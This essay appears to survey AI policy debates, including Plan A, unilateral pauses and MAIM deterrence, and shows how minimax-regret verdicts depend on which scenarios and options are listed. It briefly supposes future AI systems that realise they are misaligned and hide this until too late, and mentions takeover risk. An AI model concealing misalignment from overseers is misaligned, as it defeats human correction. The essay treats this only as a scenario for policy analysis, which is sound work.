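The test also changed Plan A. The authors wanted a deal before AI could do the work of the best programmers, then realised that much of the equipment for checking compliance did not exist. They added an emergency programme to develop it and moved that work up their list of real policy priorities.

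The authors think few people do this because everyone wants to present their own policy as excellent and their rivals' as terrible. Scrutinising your own plan may reveal embarrassing problems, while scrutinising a rival's is a lot of work "for little rhetorical gain". They began with their own plan, knowing this would draw criticism, and it did. Zvi quotes one critic who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there. A vaguer call for international cooperation would not have given the critic such a specific proposal to attack.

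The authors acknowledge that passing the test is a low bar. They compare it to a builder's blueprints, which a client should require but which are not enough to win the contract. A success story is also of little use in a regret table, which must include futures where a policy does badly. Plan A's side stories, about a secret Chinese project and about regulators who approve dangerous AI, are more useful.

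Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that it is "not very hard to design a scenario that implicitly favours a particular outcome". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly, but defends the value of planning anyway. Krier's objection still applies to anyone who reads only the main story, although the published odds and assumptions make the preferences behind the plan easier to examine than those behind most policy proposals.

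### What if AI progress stalls?

In every plan except the halt, superintelligence arrives by 2040. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the plans give too little space to a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls or slows down, and argued that deliberately slowing AI in that world would delay useful inventions for no reason. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* does include such a future. Its five scenarios range from a new "AI winter", a long slump in progress, to an intelligence explosion.

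Kokotajlo answers that the trends point away from a stall. The coding tasks that AI can finish alone have grown longer at an accelerating rate, AI companies' revenue has multiplied every year, and people who predicted that the technology was about to stall have repeatedly been wrong. These trends are good evidence that a stall is unlikely, but a scenario's likelihood has no effect on a regret table.

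Supporters disagree about how much harm Plan A would do if they were wrong. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". Zvi thinks it would be a very large mistake to adopt something as disruptive as Plan A if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Zvi's view is stronger, because foreign inspectors, self-destruct switches on data centres and the loss of trade secrets would be real drawbacks in a world that did not need them.

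Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, does not know which of these worlds he lives in. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them much more open to a slowdown. If AI stalled, the agreement would have very little downside. Zvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have crossed earlier red lines almost without noticing.

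A fixed date can also make Plan A look better than it should. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins. He now wishes the team had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same.

### What if the deal collapses?

Under Plan A, governments slow the search for better algorithms but let companies keep building data centres. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this would make the plan's collapse much more dangerous. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks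 in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (625 times faster).

One proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". America and China would each hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. America would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without bombing anyone's home territory. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since it began.

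Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked what would happen if neither country was willing to wreck its own economy. Kokotajlo conceded that a government might call the other's bluff and go ahead, but said governments would hold back from using their switches only if they thought the danger was fairly low, and they would have had years to study it. But he also says his greatest worry is regulators approving something dangerous by mistake, and a government could make the same mistake when deciding whether to use its switch.

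Davidson would rather limit new data centres and let algorithms improve. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers the original proposal, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because extra computing power would let companies use safer but less efficient kinds of AI.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two countries have no procedure for settling disagreements before they resort to destruction, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal.

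### Would a stricter halt be better?

Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people who use AI to work out how to control AI to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. In his view, the best hope for Plan A is that it would produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

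Another critic in the launch discussion wanted to restrict what researchers may publish and tell each other. If scientists can share ideas freely, the critic argued, someone may discover an algorithm so efficient that it makes AI dangerous on modest hardware, and counting large data centres would no longer help. One author replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

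Supporters of a halt accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, hurting investors and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. But they think racing is riskier.

Plan A acknowledges that Plan S might be better, and Kokotajlo says he might switch to it if he became convinced that a stable agreement could last for decades. Arms control agreements have a mixed record. Two successive nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. Alexander adds that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade, so an agreement that only delays the danger would eventually stop being enough.

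### Which entries would change the regrets?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe two of the futures that advocates of acceleration omit or treat briefly. In one, China accepts inspections, which gives racing its largest regret if AI is also hard to control. In the other, a version of Late Hazard, AI systems realise they are misaligned and hide it until it is too late to stop them. A dictatorship based on control of AI, or a world war that begins because countries fear losing the race, would also count heavily against acceleration.

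Besides the deaths that delay might cause, the regret from restricting AI would grow in futures where a secret project overtook the inspected ones, or where the deal collapsed and the computing power survived. Plan A reduces the losses from delay by assuming that expert-level AI would bring most of the benefits early. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone, and Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035. James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that such growth is realistic. If only superintelligence could deliver gains on that scale, waiting until 2040 would sacrifice much more than the scenario suggests.

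Which of these futures affect the verdict depends on how the analyst measures payoffs. If the payoff is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, a future in which AI progress stalls has no effect, because no plan leads to a takeover there and every regret is zero. The table would then leave out the objection that Plan A's supporters take most seriously, unless the analyst also put a value on lost growth, privacy and freedom.

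With that payoff, an advocate of acceleration could make racing the verdict only by adding a future in which it beats every other plan by more than 47 points. A collapse of the deal would not be enough if racing was only 25 percent safe before. Easily controlled AI would not be enough either, because the slower plans would then be safe too. The advocate would need a future with both, such as one in which a careful company could have controlled superintelligence, but a reckless secret project built it first while the inspected companies waited.

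## When is a selective list manipulation, and when is it honest disagreement?

Even people who share the same fears about AI disagree about how to describe the options. In October 2026, Scott Alexander, the blogger who contributed to Plan A, published "Against SURA", where SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz 2026) reprints his definition. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger of AI seriously must stop building it, even if the race will continue without that company. Its employees should quit whatever their role, and a country that shares the concern should ban or heavily restrict AI even if it expects China to carry on. Alexander says supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

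Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that survival may then depend on Plan C, in which the more careful companies keep their lead and use it for safety work at the last moment. If those companies stopped now, they would lose the lead that Plan C requires.

### Two versions of a unilateral pause

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied on 3 November that Alexander was attacking a weaker version of the position than its better advocates hold, and that Alexander admits this deep in the essay. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a leading company that announces it has stopped making its AI more capable. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves staff to safety work and products. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it starts training again.

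Replacing one version with the other can change the minimax-regret verdict, as these invented payoffs show.

| Option | Payoff if rivals would follow | Payoff if rivals would race on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead (Plan C) | 45 | 45 |
| Stop for good | 80 | 5 |
| Pause, and resume if nobody follows | 80 | 35 |

If the list has only Plan C and stopping for good, Plan C wins with a largest regret of 35, against 40 for stopping. If Irving's pause replaces stopping for good, the pause wins with a largest regret of 10. The pause also wins when all three options are listed. It dominates stopping for good, so adding stopping for good to the list doesn't change the verdict as long as the pause is there too.

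The result depends on how bad a failed pause would be. Irving's version loses to Plan C if its payoff is below 10 when rivals keep racing, which could happen if the company had only a small lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead it can use. Almost any pause would use that up, but Plan C would also have very little lead to work with, so its payoff of 45 would be too high as well.

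Rivals who know that a pause will end may also wait it out. And the company would have to judge whether others were following, probably from ambiguous evidence. Irving makes a similar argument against Alexander, that getting a company to promise to pause if others do is not necessarily easier than getting it to pause, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence.

Another critic, Vitalik Buterin (2026), argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C is functionally the same as an openly jingoistic race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI first. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in part in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeats that he would prefer a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the more careful companies. He objects only to making the better side "unilaterally surrender" if bargaining fails,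 which he compares to asking Ukraine to surrender or asking a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

These comparisons fit SURA as Alexander defined it, but they don't answer Irving. A pause that ends if nobody follows is more like a ceasefire that lapses if the other side keeps firing. In Pace's comparison, a Mexican drug cartel plans a coup, and a citizens' militia plans to seize power first, arrest the cartel and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartel should reward the militia or arrest it too. Unlike Alexander's wars, which have only two sides, Pace's story includes a government that can stop both the cartel and the militia.

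Buterin's description also changes the list of options by treating Plan C and an outright race as one plan. This hides the fact that Plan C was clearly safer in Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040*, although it is safer only if the companies do slow down at the end.

Alexander has made Irving's complaint himself. In his earlier satire *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both pause, and the opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses alone.

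### A missing option and three unattractive ones

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the wider debate neglects a class of options. Their chart plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Many heads of AI companies take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that view, and so concentrate on slowing AI down. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues find too few people who take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

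In their example from medicine, one camp expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next how to make drug testing faster, for instance through computer simulation. If trials are the bottleneck for new cures, delaying AI by a year would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom and Barnett estimate, and reforming the trials could save many lives at any pace of AI development.

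"Missing" is too strong, as Kapoor and colleagues partly concede when they say that other organisations already work in this quadrant. They also drew the chart to introduce their own new research organisation, STABL, which they placed in the neglected quadrant. A government could reform drug trials under Accelerate, Staged or Restrict, so an analyst might do better to add the reform to all three than to list it as a competing option.

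*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names the alternatives to its proposal, but does so to "highlight their flaws". The alternatives are a hands-off approach, a moratorium and an attempt by one side to gain a monopoly. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening retaliation.

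Hendrycks and colleagues consider a moratorium admirable but not viable. Yet MAIM, like a moratorium, requires governments to detect a dangerous project abroad and be willing to act against it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that acting could mean cyberattacks on foreign data centres or even military strikes on the power supplies and computing equipment used for training. Anyone who doubts that governments would enforce a ban has reason to doubt that they would bomb a data centre. But sabotage has an advantage over a treaty because it does not require the rival's consent.

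Hendrycks and colleagues also describe MAIM as the default situation great powers are already in. If so, foreign sabotage belongs in the scenarios, where it would count against racing. Only the parts a government can choose, such as how openly to threaten sabotage, belong on its list of options.

Policy papers normally compare a favoured plan with less attractive ones, and *AI 2040* does too. Hendrycks and colleagues are unusually frank about their purpose. Whether their comparison is fair depends largely on which version of each alternative they chose. For example, "moratorium" could mean anything from a bare promise to stop to an inspected slowdown.

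### Why honest people write different lists

Here, a selective list counts as manipulative when its author chooses entries for their effect on the verdict and lets readers believe there was another reason. A list can be very lopsided without being manipulative, because people sincerely disagree about what is possible, feasible and worth wanting.

People can honestly disagree about whether extinction belongs among the scenarios. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone within the next three years. A table by Decker for those years could leave extinction out, while Yudkowsky and Soares would make it central to theirs. People also disagree about which options are feasible. CA23 doubts that there will be a lead to use, and so might remove Plan C from a list of options where Alexander would keep it.

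People often disagree about facts and values at once, as they do over whether a halt might become permanent. Grace thinks the risk of never restarting is low, and that the harm from too much regulation is tiny beside the harm from too little (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). Grace compares worrying about a permanent stop to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames, for fear of never getting warm again.

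In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) thinks a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an AI winter, after which restarting would be hard. The writer also thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The investment argument is better evidence that a pause would lead to a long delay than to a permanent stop, since wolajacy expects computer chips to keep improving. Still, Grace and wolajacy both state their reasons openly. Grace could leave a permanent halt off the list of futures, and wolajacy could treat it as the most important entry, without either trying to mislead anyone.

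Disagreement this deep can look like bad faith from the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a category that they say includes electricity and the internet. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the choice of the word "normal" as a rhetorical move. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

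### Entries that the author does not believe in

One possible sign of manipulation is an entry that its author does not believe in. To show this, a critic needs evidence of the author's view from outside the list, such as published odds, private messages or a vote.

Doubting that something will happen is not enough. Hausfather and Peters wanted scientists to keep using RCP8.5 although they thought it unlikely, and *AI 2040* recommends Plan A without expecting governments to adopt it.

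A better test for an option is whether its sponsor would accept it if it won. Someone who proposes the Perfect Crash Programme but would vote against funding it has probably listed it to make Accelerate look better. But they may have meant it as an ideal against which to measure real policies, and if they say so, they haven't deceived the reader.

### Uneven standards of feasibility

Critics can often find uneven standards without knowing the author's motives. They can apply an assumption the author makes about one option to another and see whether the verdict changes. In the Lifeboat Foundation's calculator, swapping the rules for the labs reversed the result. Critics can test *Superintelligence Strategy* the same way, by asking whether governments that could carry out MAIM could also enforce a moratorium.

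The method can mislead when the options really differ. Plan A may be wrong to expect its deal to outlast a complete halt, but it gives a reason for treating the two agreements differently. People also look harder for faults in plans they dislike, usually without noticing, so uneven standards are good evidence of bias but weak evidence that the bias is deliberate.

### Options that the author knew about and left out

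Every list leaves something out, so to call a list manipulative, a critic has to show that the author knew of the missing option, thought it feasible and had no good reason to omit it. The evidence can come from the author's earlier writings, drafts and replies to readers. Irving makes this kind of accusation in claiming that Alexander concedes the point deep in the essay.

But Alexander may have been answering people who want an unconditional stop. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him, also describes SURA as asking companies to stop "even without reciprocity". Anyone who believes building potentially lethal AI is wrong whatever others do would not want the company to resume if no other company stopped. Mowshowitz thinks extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable forms to help it on balance.

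Alexander also presented the definition as his own grouping and interpretation of other people's ideas, which suggests he was not hiding a choice. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that he examined one version of a unilateral pause and his conclusion does not carry over to a better one. An analyst can correct that by adding Irving's version to the list of options, without deciding what Alexander intended.

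A selective list is less likely to mislead if the writer discloses the selection, especially near the start. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, say in their opening paragraph that other options exist and that they will discuss only two. A disclosure deep in a long essay reaches fewer people, and it can disappear when others summarise the argument. Decker, in a summary of SURA published on 2 November, wrote that its supporters want to "gamble everything" on stopping AI through politics, which goes further than the definition Mowshowitz reprints.

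### A list changed after the author saw the verdict

Suppose an analyst who favours Restrict runs the original worked example, sees Staged win, and then adds Late Hazard. The scenario may be realistic, but if the analyst would have stopped looking for scenarios if Restrict had won the first time, Late Hazard is in the table because of the verdict. An analyst could select entries this way even if each one is reasonable, by testing several and keeping only those that helped the preferred option.

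To show manipulation, a critic needs dated versions of the list and the result each one produced, and outsiders rarely have either. Even a complete record can be hard to interpret, because people also make changes when they learn something. Plan A made changes when its own story exposed a gap. Herd and cousin_it also exchanged statements in private, revised them in response to each other and ended up much closer together.

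Changes are more suspicious if an author makes them only after unwelcome results and stops as soon as the favoured option wins. An author who also publishes revisions that hurt the favoured option is probably trying to get the answer right.

### Riker and winning by restructuring the choice

The political scientist William Riker regarded much of this behaviour as a normal part of politics. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he used the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by changing the situation in which people choose, instead of persuading them to want something else. A politician might control the agenda, vote strategically or introduce a new issue that splits the other side.

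One of Riker's cases comes from a letter by the Roman senator Pliny the Younger. A consul had died, and the Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute his freed slaves. Pliny wanted acquittal, which had more support than either punishment but apparently not a majority. If the Senate first voted on guilt, the supporters of banishment and execution would combine and win. Pliny argued that the Senate should instead count all three groups separately, so that the largest would prevail. The Senate agreed, but the leader of the group that wanted execution then backed banishment instead, which apparently won.

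Pliny changed how the Senate would vote without changing any senator's opinion of the freedmen, and his opponent defeated him by removing an option. Both acted in public, and Pliny made a reasonable case for his procedure. Riker's "manipulation" therefore includes open manoeuvres that fall outside the narrower definition used here.

Riker also thought that this was how losing sides brought neglected questions into politics. In his account, American politicians who kept losing on economic issues broke up the winning coalition by pressing the issue of slavery. Many of them also sincerely opposed slavery, so an issue can be real even when politicians have a strategic motive for raising it. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's main cases, including the one on slavery, in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that they do not show what Riker claimed.

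### Do rival lists expose each other?

One defence of open advocacy is that if all sides restructure choices, they will catch each other doing it. Buterin quotes an older essay in which Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence and rhetoric work equally well for anyone. By that standard, tailoring a list is a symmetric weapon, since decoys and omissions can serve either side. Giving reasons for each entry is closer to an asymmetric one, because opponents can check the reasons.

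The dispute over SURA gives this defence some support. By 3 November, readers of "Against SURA" could find both Mowshowitz's long rebuttal and Irving's alternative, and nobody had to prove bad faith to show them the missing option.

Criticizing an unrealistic option can reduce its influence on a debate, but the option keeps its full effect in a regret table until someone removes it.

The defence also assumes that someone will write the rival list. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. If so, the futures and policies that matter most to the left may be missing from the lists because nobody has proposed them. Writing a credible alternative also takes time and expertise.

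Money can make that work easier for some sides than for others. Decker's post against SURA carries an advertisement for its sponsor, the company Mechanize, and a promise that the sponsorship does not affect Decker's views. That may well be true, but sponsors can still influence a debate by helping writers who already agree with them publish more.

Private access to decision makers is another problem. Irving could answer Alexander because Alexander had published his argument. If a company or campaign group gives a minister a short list of options in a private meeting, its rivals may not learn what was on it until after the minister has decided.

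## What does publishing results across alternative lists show?

Adding a missing option can correct a single list, and a similar approach works for whole lists. Instead of arguing over whose futures and policies belong in the analysis, an analyst can run the calculation with each side's list and publish all the answers. This is sensitivity analysis across alternative sets, and it has four steps:

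1. Collect the rival scenario sets and option menus.
2. Estimate a payoff for every option in every scenario, including pairs that come from opposing sides.
3. Find the minimax-regret verdict for each combination of a scenario set and a menu.
4. Publish every verdict with its margin over the runner-up, its deciding scenario and the smallest change that would reverse it.

### Sixteen verdicts from twenty payoffs

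The worked example now has four scenarios and five options. The only new payoffs below are those of the Perfect Crash Programme and the Flawless Treaty in the two added scenarios.

| Option | Benign | Hazard | Rival | Late Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 10 | 90 | 2 |
| Staged | 70 | 50 | 14 | 15 |
| Restrict | 40 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| Perfect Crash Programme | 170 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Flawless Treaty | 20 | 150 | 0 | 80 |

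Filling in the new cells already reveals a contradiction. By definition, every country obeys the Flawless Treaty, but in the Rival scenario a hostile country races ahead. The payoff of 0 makes sense only if the rival signs the treaty and then cheats. The treaty's sponsor did not have to address this contradiction while the treaty appeared only beside Benign and Hazard.

Pairing each of four scenario sets with each of four option menus gives sixteen verdicts. The number after each verdict is its margin, the runner-up's largest regret minus the winner's.

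| Menu | Benign and Hazard | Plus Rival | Plus Late Hazard | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three options | Staged, 30 | Accelerate, 6 | Restrict, 5 | Staged, 2 |
| Plus the crash programme | Accelerate, 10 | Accelerate, 10 | Accelerate, 2 | Accelerate, 2 |
| Plus the treaty | Restrict, 10 | Restrict, 5 | Restrict, 10 | Restrict, 5 |
| Plus both | Staged, 30 | Staged, 30 | Staged, 30 | Staged, 30 |

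An advocate of any of the three original policies could publish one cell of this grid to support it, with correct arithmetic. Publishing all sixteen lets readers see what the verdict depends on. Eight pairs of cells differ only in whether the crash programme is an option, and the verdict changes in seven of them. Including the treaty also changes the verdict in seven of eight pairs, while including Rival or Late Hazard changes it in only two each. People debating this table should settle whether the crash programme and the treaty are real options before arguing about the futures.

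If they reject both, only the top row remains, and the dispute is about Rival and Late Hazard. A full report of that row would look like this.

| Scenarios | Winner and its deciding scenario | Runner-up and its deciding scenario | A change that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign and Hazard | Staged, 30, in both | Restrict, 60, Benign | Staged gets 40 in Benign, not 70 |
| Plus Rival | Accelerate, 70, Hazard | Staged, 76, Rival | Staged gets 20 in Rival, not 14 |
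| Plus Late Hazard | Restrict, 60, Benign | Staged, 65, Late Hazard | Staged gets 20 in Late Hazard, not 15 |
| Plus both | Staged, 76, Rival | Accelerate, 78, Late Hazard | Staged gets 12 in Rival, not 14 |

In each row the payoff has to change by exactly the margin, and this holds in general as long as the winner has some regret. Lowering the winner's payoff in its deciding scenario by the margin produces a tie, and no smaller change to a single payoff does. The margin is therefore the smallest error in one estimate that could put the verdict in doubt.

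Several much smaller errors can together have the same effect as one large error. In the last row, Staged leads by 2 points. If Accelerate's payoff in Rival is half a point too low and Staged's is half a point too high, Staged's largest regret is 77. Similar half-point errors in Late Hazard would bring Accelerate's largest regret down to 77 as well. Nobody can estimate the value of an AI policy to within half a point out of 100, so an honest analyst would report that cell as a tie.

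### Why not merge all the lists into one?

Staged comfortably wins the bottom right cell, which contains every scenario and every option. It wins because the two decoys happen to offset each other, so the result isn't neutral. If the crash programme's sponsor claimed a payoff of 220 in Benign instead of 170, Accelerate would win on the merged list, with a largest regret of 140 against 150 for Staged.

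The full grid makes this harder to get away with. In all four cells that include the crash programme but not the treaty, a payoff of 220 makes the crash programme itself the winner, so its sponsor would have to defend a policy that may have been listed only to help Accelerate. A reader who saw only the merged result would see Accelerate win and the crash programme lose.

### Six, five and five are not probabilities

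Staged wins six cells, Accelerate five and Restrict five. The sixteen lists exist because two scenarios and two options were in dispute, and nobody drew them at random from all reasonable lists. The counts therefore don't show that Staged has a 6 in 16 chance of being the right policy, or even that it is slightly ahead.

The cells are also not separate evidence. With both decoys on the menu, neither added scenario changes any option's largest regret, so the four cells in the bottom row repeat a single result. Without that row, Staged would have two wins and the other two policies five each.

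Counting also rewards duplication, which has no effect in a single regret table, where the same catastrophe or policy can be listed twice without changing the result. Suppose an advocate of acceleration proposes a fifth menu, with the original three options and a crash programme that yields 160 in Benign instead of 170. Without any new evidence about AI, Accelerate wins all four new cells and leads the count with nine cells to six and five.

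A count of wins also doesn't show how badly a policy does when it loses. Accelerate and Restrict win equally often, but Accelerate's largest regret in the grid is 140 and Restrict's is 130.

### Do different scenarios change the ranking in real models?

The worked example was built to produce reversals, so it cannot show how common they are. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), McPhail, Maier and colleagues ran a much larger test on the Lake Problem, a standard imaginary case in which a town earns money by polluting a lake that may suddenly deteriorate. They compared 4,611 plans to control pollution over a century. Each scenario combined five uncertain quantities, such as how quickly the lake cleans itself.

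McPhail and colleagues grouped 18,000 scenarios into 300 sets of 20 to 100. In some sets the scenarios were spread evenly over the possible values, in some they clustered around four distinct futures, and in others they ran in a line from the worst conditions to the best. They then scored every plan on each set with eleven measures of robustness, including minimax regret.

The scores often differed by more than 10 percent between kinds of scenario set, but most measures, including minimax regret, ranked the plans in nearly the same order. The number of scenarios in a set made little difference. This is evidence that changing the scenarios does not always overturn a decision.

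The experiment is weaker evidence about advocates, because nobody in it was trying to favour a plan and the menu stayed the same. The measure of agreement also covers the whole ranking, by comparing every pair of plans. If the second-best of the 4,611 plans overtook the best, only one of about 10.6 million pairs would change, so the ranking would look almost perfectly stable although the verdict had changed. That may not matter if the top two plans are nearly identical, as neighbouring pollution limits might be, but it would matter a great deal if they were Accelerate and Restrict.

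McPhail and colleagues warn that their results probably apply only to this case, and they describe an earlier experiment that had the opposite result. In that experiment, Kwakkel and colleagues compared a fixed plan for an airport with one that adapts as demand changes. The fixed plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide.

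Another test asked whether analysts can avoid the problem by taking no view about which futures are likely. Planners who call their method "scenario-neutral" vary each uncertain factor over a range and treat every combination as equally plausible. In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), Quinn and colleagues object that someone still has to choose the ranges and decide whether the factors move together. They modelled hundreds of holders of water rights in the Colorado River Basin with four sets of scenarios:

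- neutral samples centred on recent history
- futures based on climate projections
- futures based on reconstructions of the distant past
- neutral samples wide enough to cover all of the above

The four sets gave different results for which users were most secure and which factors mattered most. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reported that the pattern of shortages and the choice of what to monitor could vary greatly. Quinn and colleagues recommend that planners work with many competing hypotheses, because nobody knows which scenarios are most plausible.

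The two studies are compatible because McPhail and colleagues ranked policies, while Quinn and colleagues ranked water users by how well they would cope. Using a different set of scenarios could change which users suffer most in a drought without changing which policy ranks highest.

Scenarios may have more influence when analysts also use them to design the options. In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, a computer searched for the best designs for a Tanzanian river basin under different groups of climate scenarios, and the designs it found differed in important ways. Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, cite evidence that a few extreme scenarios in such a search can lead to costly or risky decisions. Many AI policies also begin as responses to a particular future. Plan A, for instance, is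 a response to a race between America and China. Testing such a plan against other scenarios without redesigning it for them probably understates how much the scenarios matter.

British planners have tried publishing alternatives in a modest form. After Zachary showed National Grid how two extreme cases had determined its 2015 capacity figure, the company included a thorough analysis of sensitivities in its 2017 report. Anderson and Zachary write that the 2017 recommendation held up. The analysis gave the expert panel something specific to dispute, but it did not settle which cases belonged on the list, and the panel and National Grid disagreed about that the same year.

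### Multiverse analysis

Researchers in psychology and the social sciences face a similar problem when they decide which unusual values to discard, which variables to control for and which statistical model to use. Several choices may be reasonable, so a researcher can try many and report the one that gives the most striking result. In 2016 Steegen and colleagues proposed "multiverse analysis", which means running the analysis on every data set that reasonable choices could produce. Later researchers extended it to choices of statistical model. Each combination of choices is a "universe", much like a cell in the grid.

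*Boba* (2020), which introduced software for reporting results across alternative analyses, argues that reporting the full range makes a study more transparent than reporting only the results that fit a narrative. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed an earlier study in 3,072 ways, and only six of them (0.2 percent) reproduced all four of that study's findings.

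Like the count of six, five and five, the 0.2 percent figure needs careful reading, because on its own it makes the original study look worse than the details justify. A universe had to match on all four findings to be one of the six. In about a third of the universes, at least one statistical model could not be fitted, which is little evidence of whether the original finding was true. In another third, at least one result pointed the opposite way, though such reversals were rare for two of the four findings.

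Specialists disagree about how to read these results. According to *IPMAN* (2026), most scholars use a multiverse to find out which analytical choices matter, and oppose using it to estimate the true answer. *IPMAN* adds that the usual ways of reporting results do not support that reading. Its example is an analysis with 3.6 billion specifications, whose results suggested that political science research lacks robustness.

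Some researchers summarise a multiverse with a single number, such as the median of all the estimates. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains that estimates controlling for different variables measure different things, so their median may have no natural meaning. The regret grid has the same problem. A regret of 70 when the treaty is available measures something different from a regret of 70 when it isn't, so their average has no clear meaning.

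*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) warns that a multiverse analysis can appear to settle the question, especially when critics run one after the original study is published. It recommends using the method to identify which defensible choices change the conclusion, and that authors run one themselves as part of the original work. An advocate who published a grid alongside a favoured policy would be doing the same, and critics would not have to guess the payoffs.

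People will find it harder to agree on which lists are reasonable than on which statistical choices are reasonable in a multiverse analysis. Statisticians can often reject a choice because the model violates known properties of the data, but people deciding whether Late Hazard belongs on a list have no data on it.

### Sensitivity auditing

Even a complete grid uses one person's payoffs and framing of the question. In 2013, Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in the statistics of modelling, and several colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and records how the output changes. An auditor also asks who built the model, for what purpose, and what assumptions it relies on.

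Saltelli and colleagues set out seven rules. Auditors should watch for mathematics used to impress rather than inform, look for hidden assumptions, and check whether the modellers have understated the uncertainty in their inputs. Modellers should find their own sensitive assumptions before critics do, make the model transparent, and explore all the assumptions together instead of varying one at a time. They should also "do the right sums" by checking that the model addresses the question that matters.

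The Lifeboat Foundation's calculator shows the difference between the two checks. An ordinary sensitivity analysis might cut the chance of failure at each of the 12 labs in the pause case from 38 percent to 10 percent. The chance of doom from AI would still be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent, compared with 9.7 percent under open development, so the verdict against pausing would look robust. An auditor would question why the calculator applies different rules to the labs in the two cases and find that swapping the rules reverses the verdict.

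Sensitivity auditing is limited because it has no formula. Two auditors can disagree about which assumptions are suspicious, and an auditor may also have an agenda. It works best as a source of new rows and columns for the grid, where other people can see how each suspicious assumption affects the results.

### Would a different rule make the grid unnecessary?

Anderson and Zachary suggest two changes to minimax regret that might make it less sensitive to the list. One is to measure each option against the median payoff on the menu instead of the best. If the payoffs in a scenario are 100, 70 and 40, the option that yields 40 has a median regret of 30, compared with a regret of 60 when measured against the best payoff. An option that beats the median has a negative median regret. The analyst still picks the option whose largest median regret is smallest.

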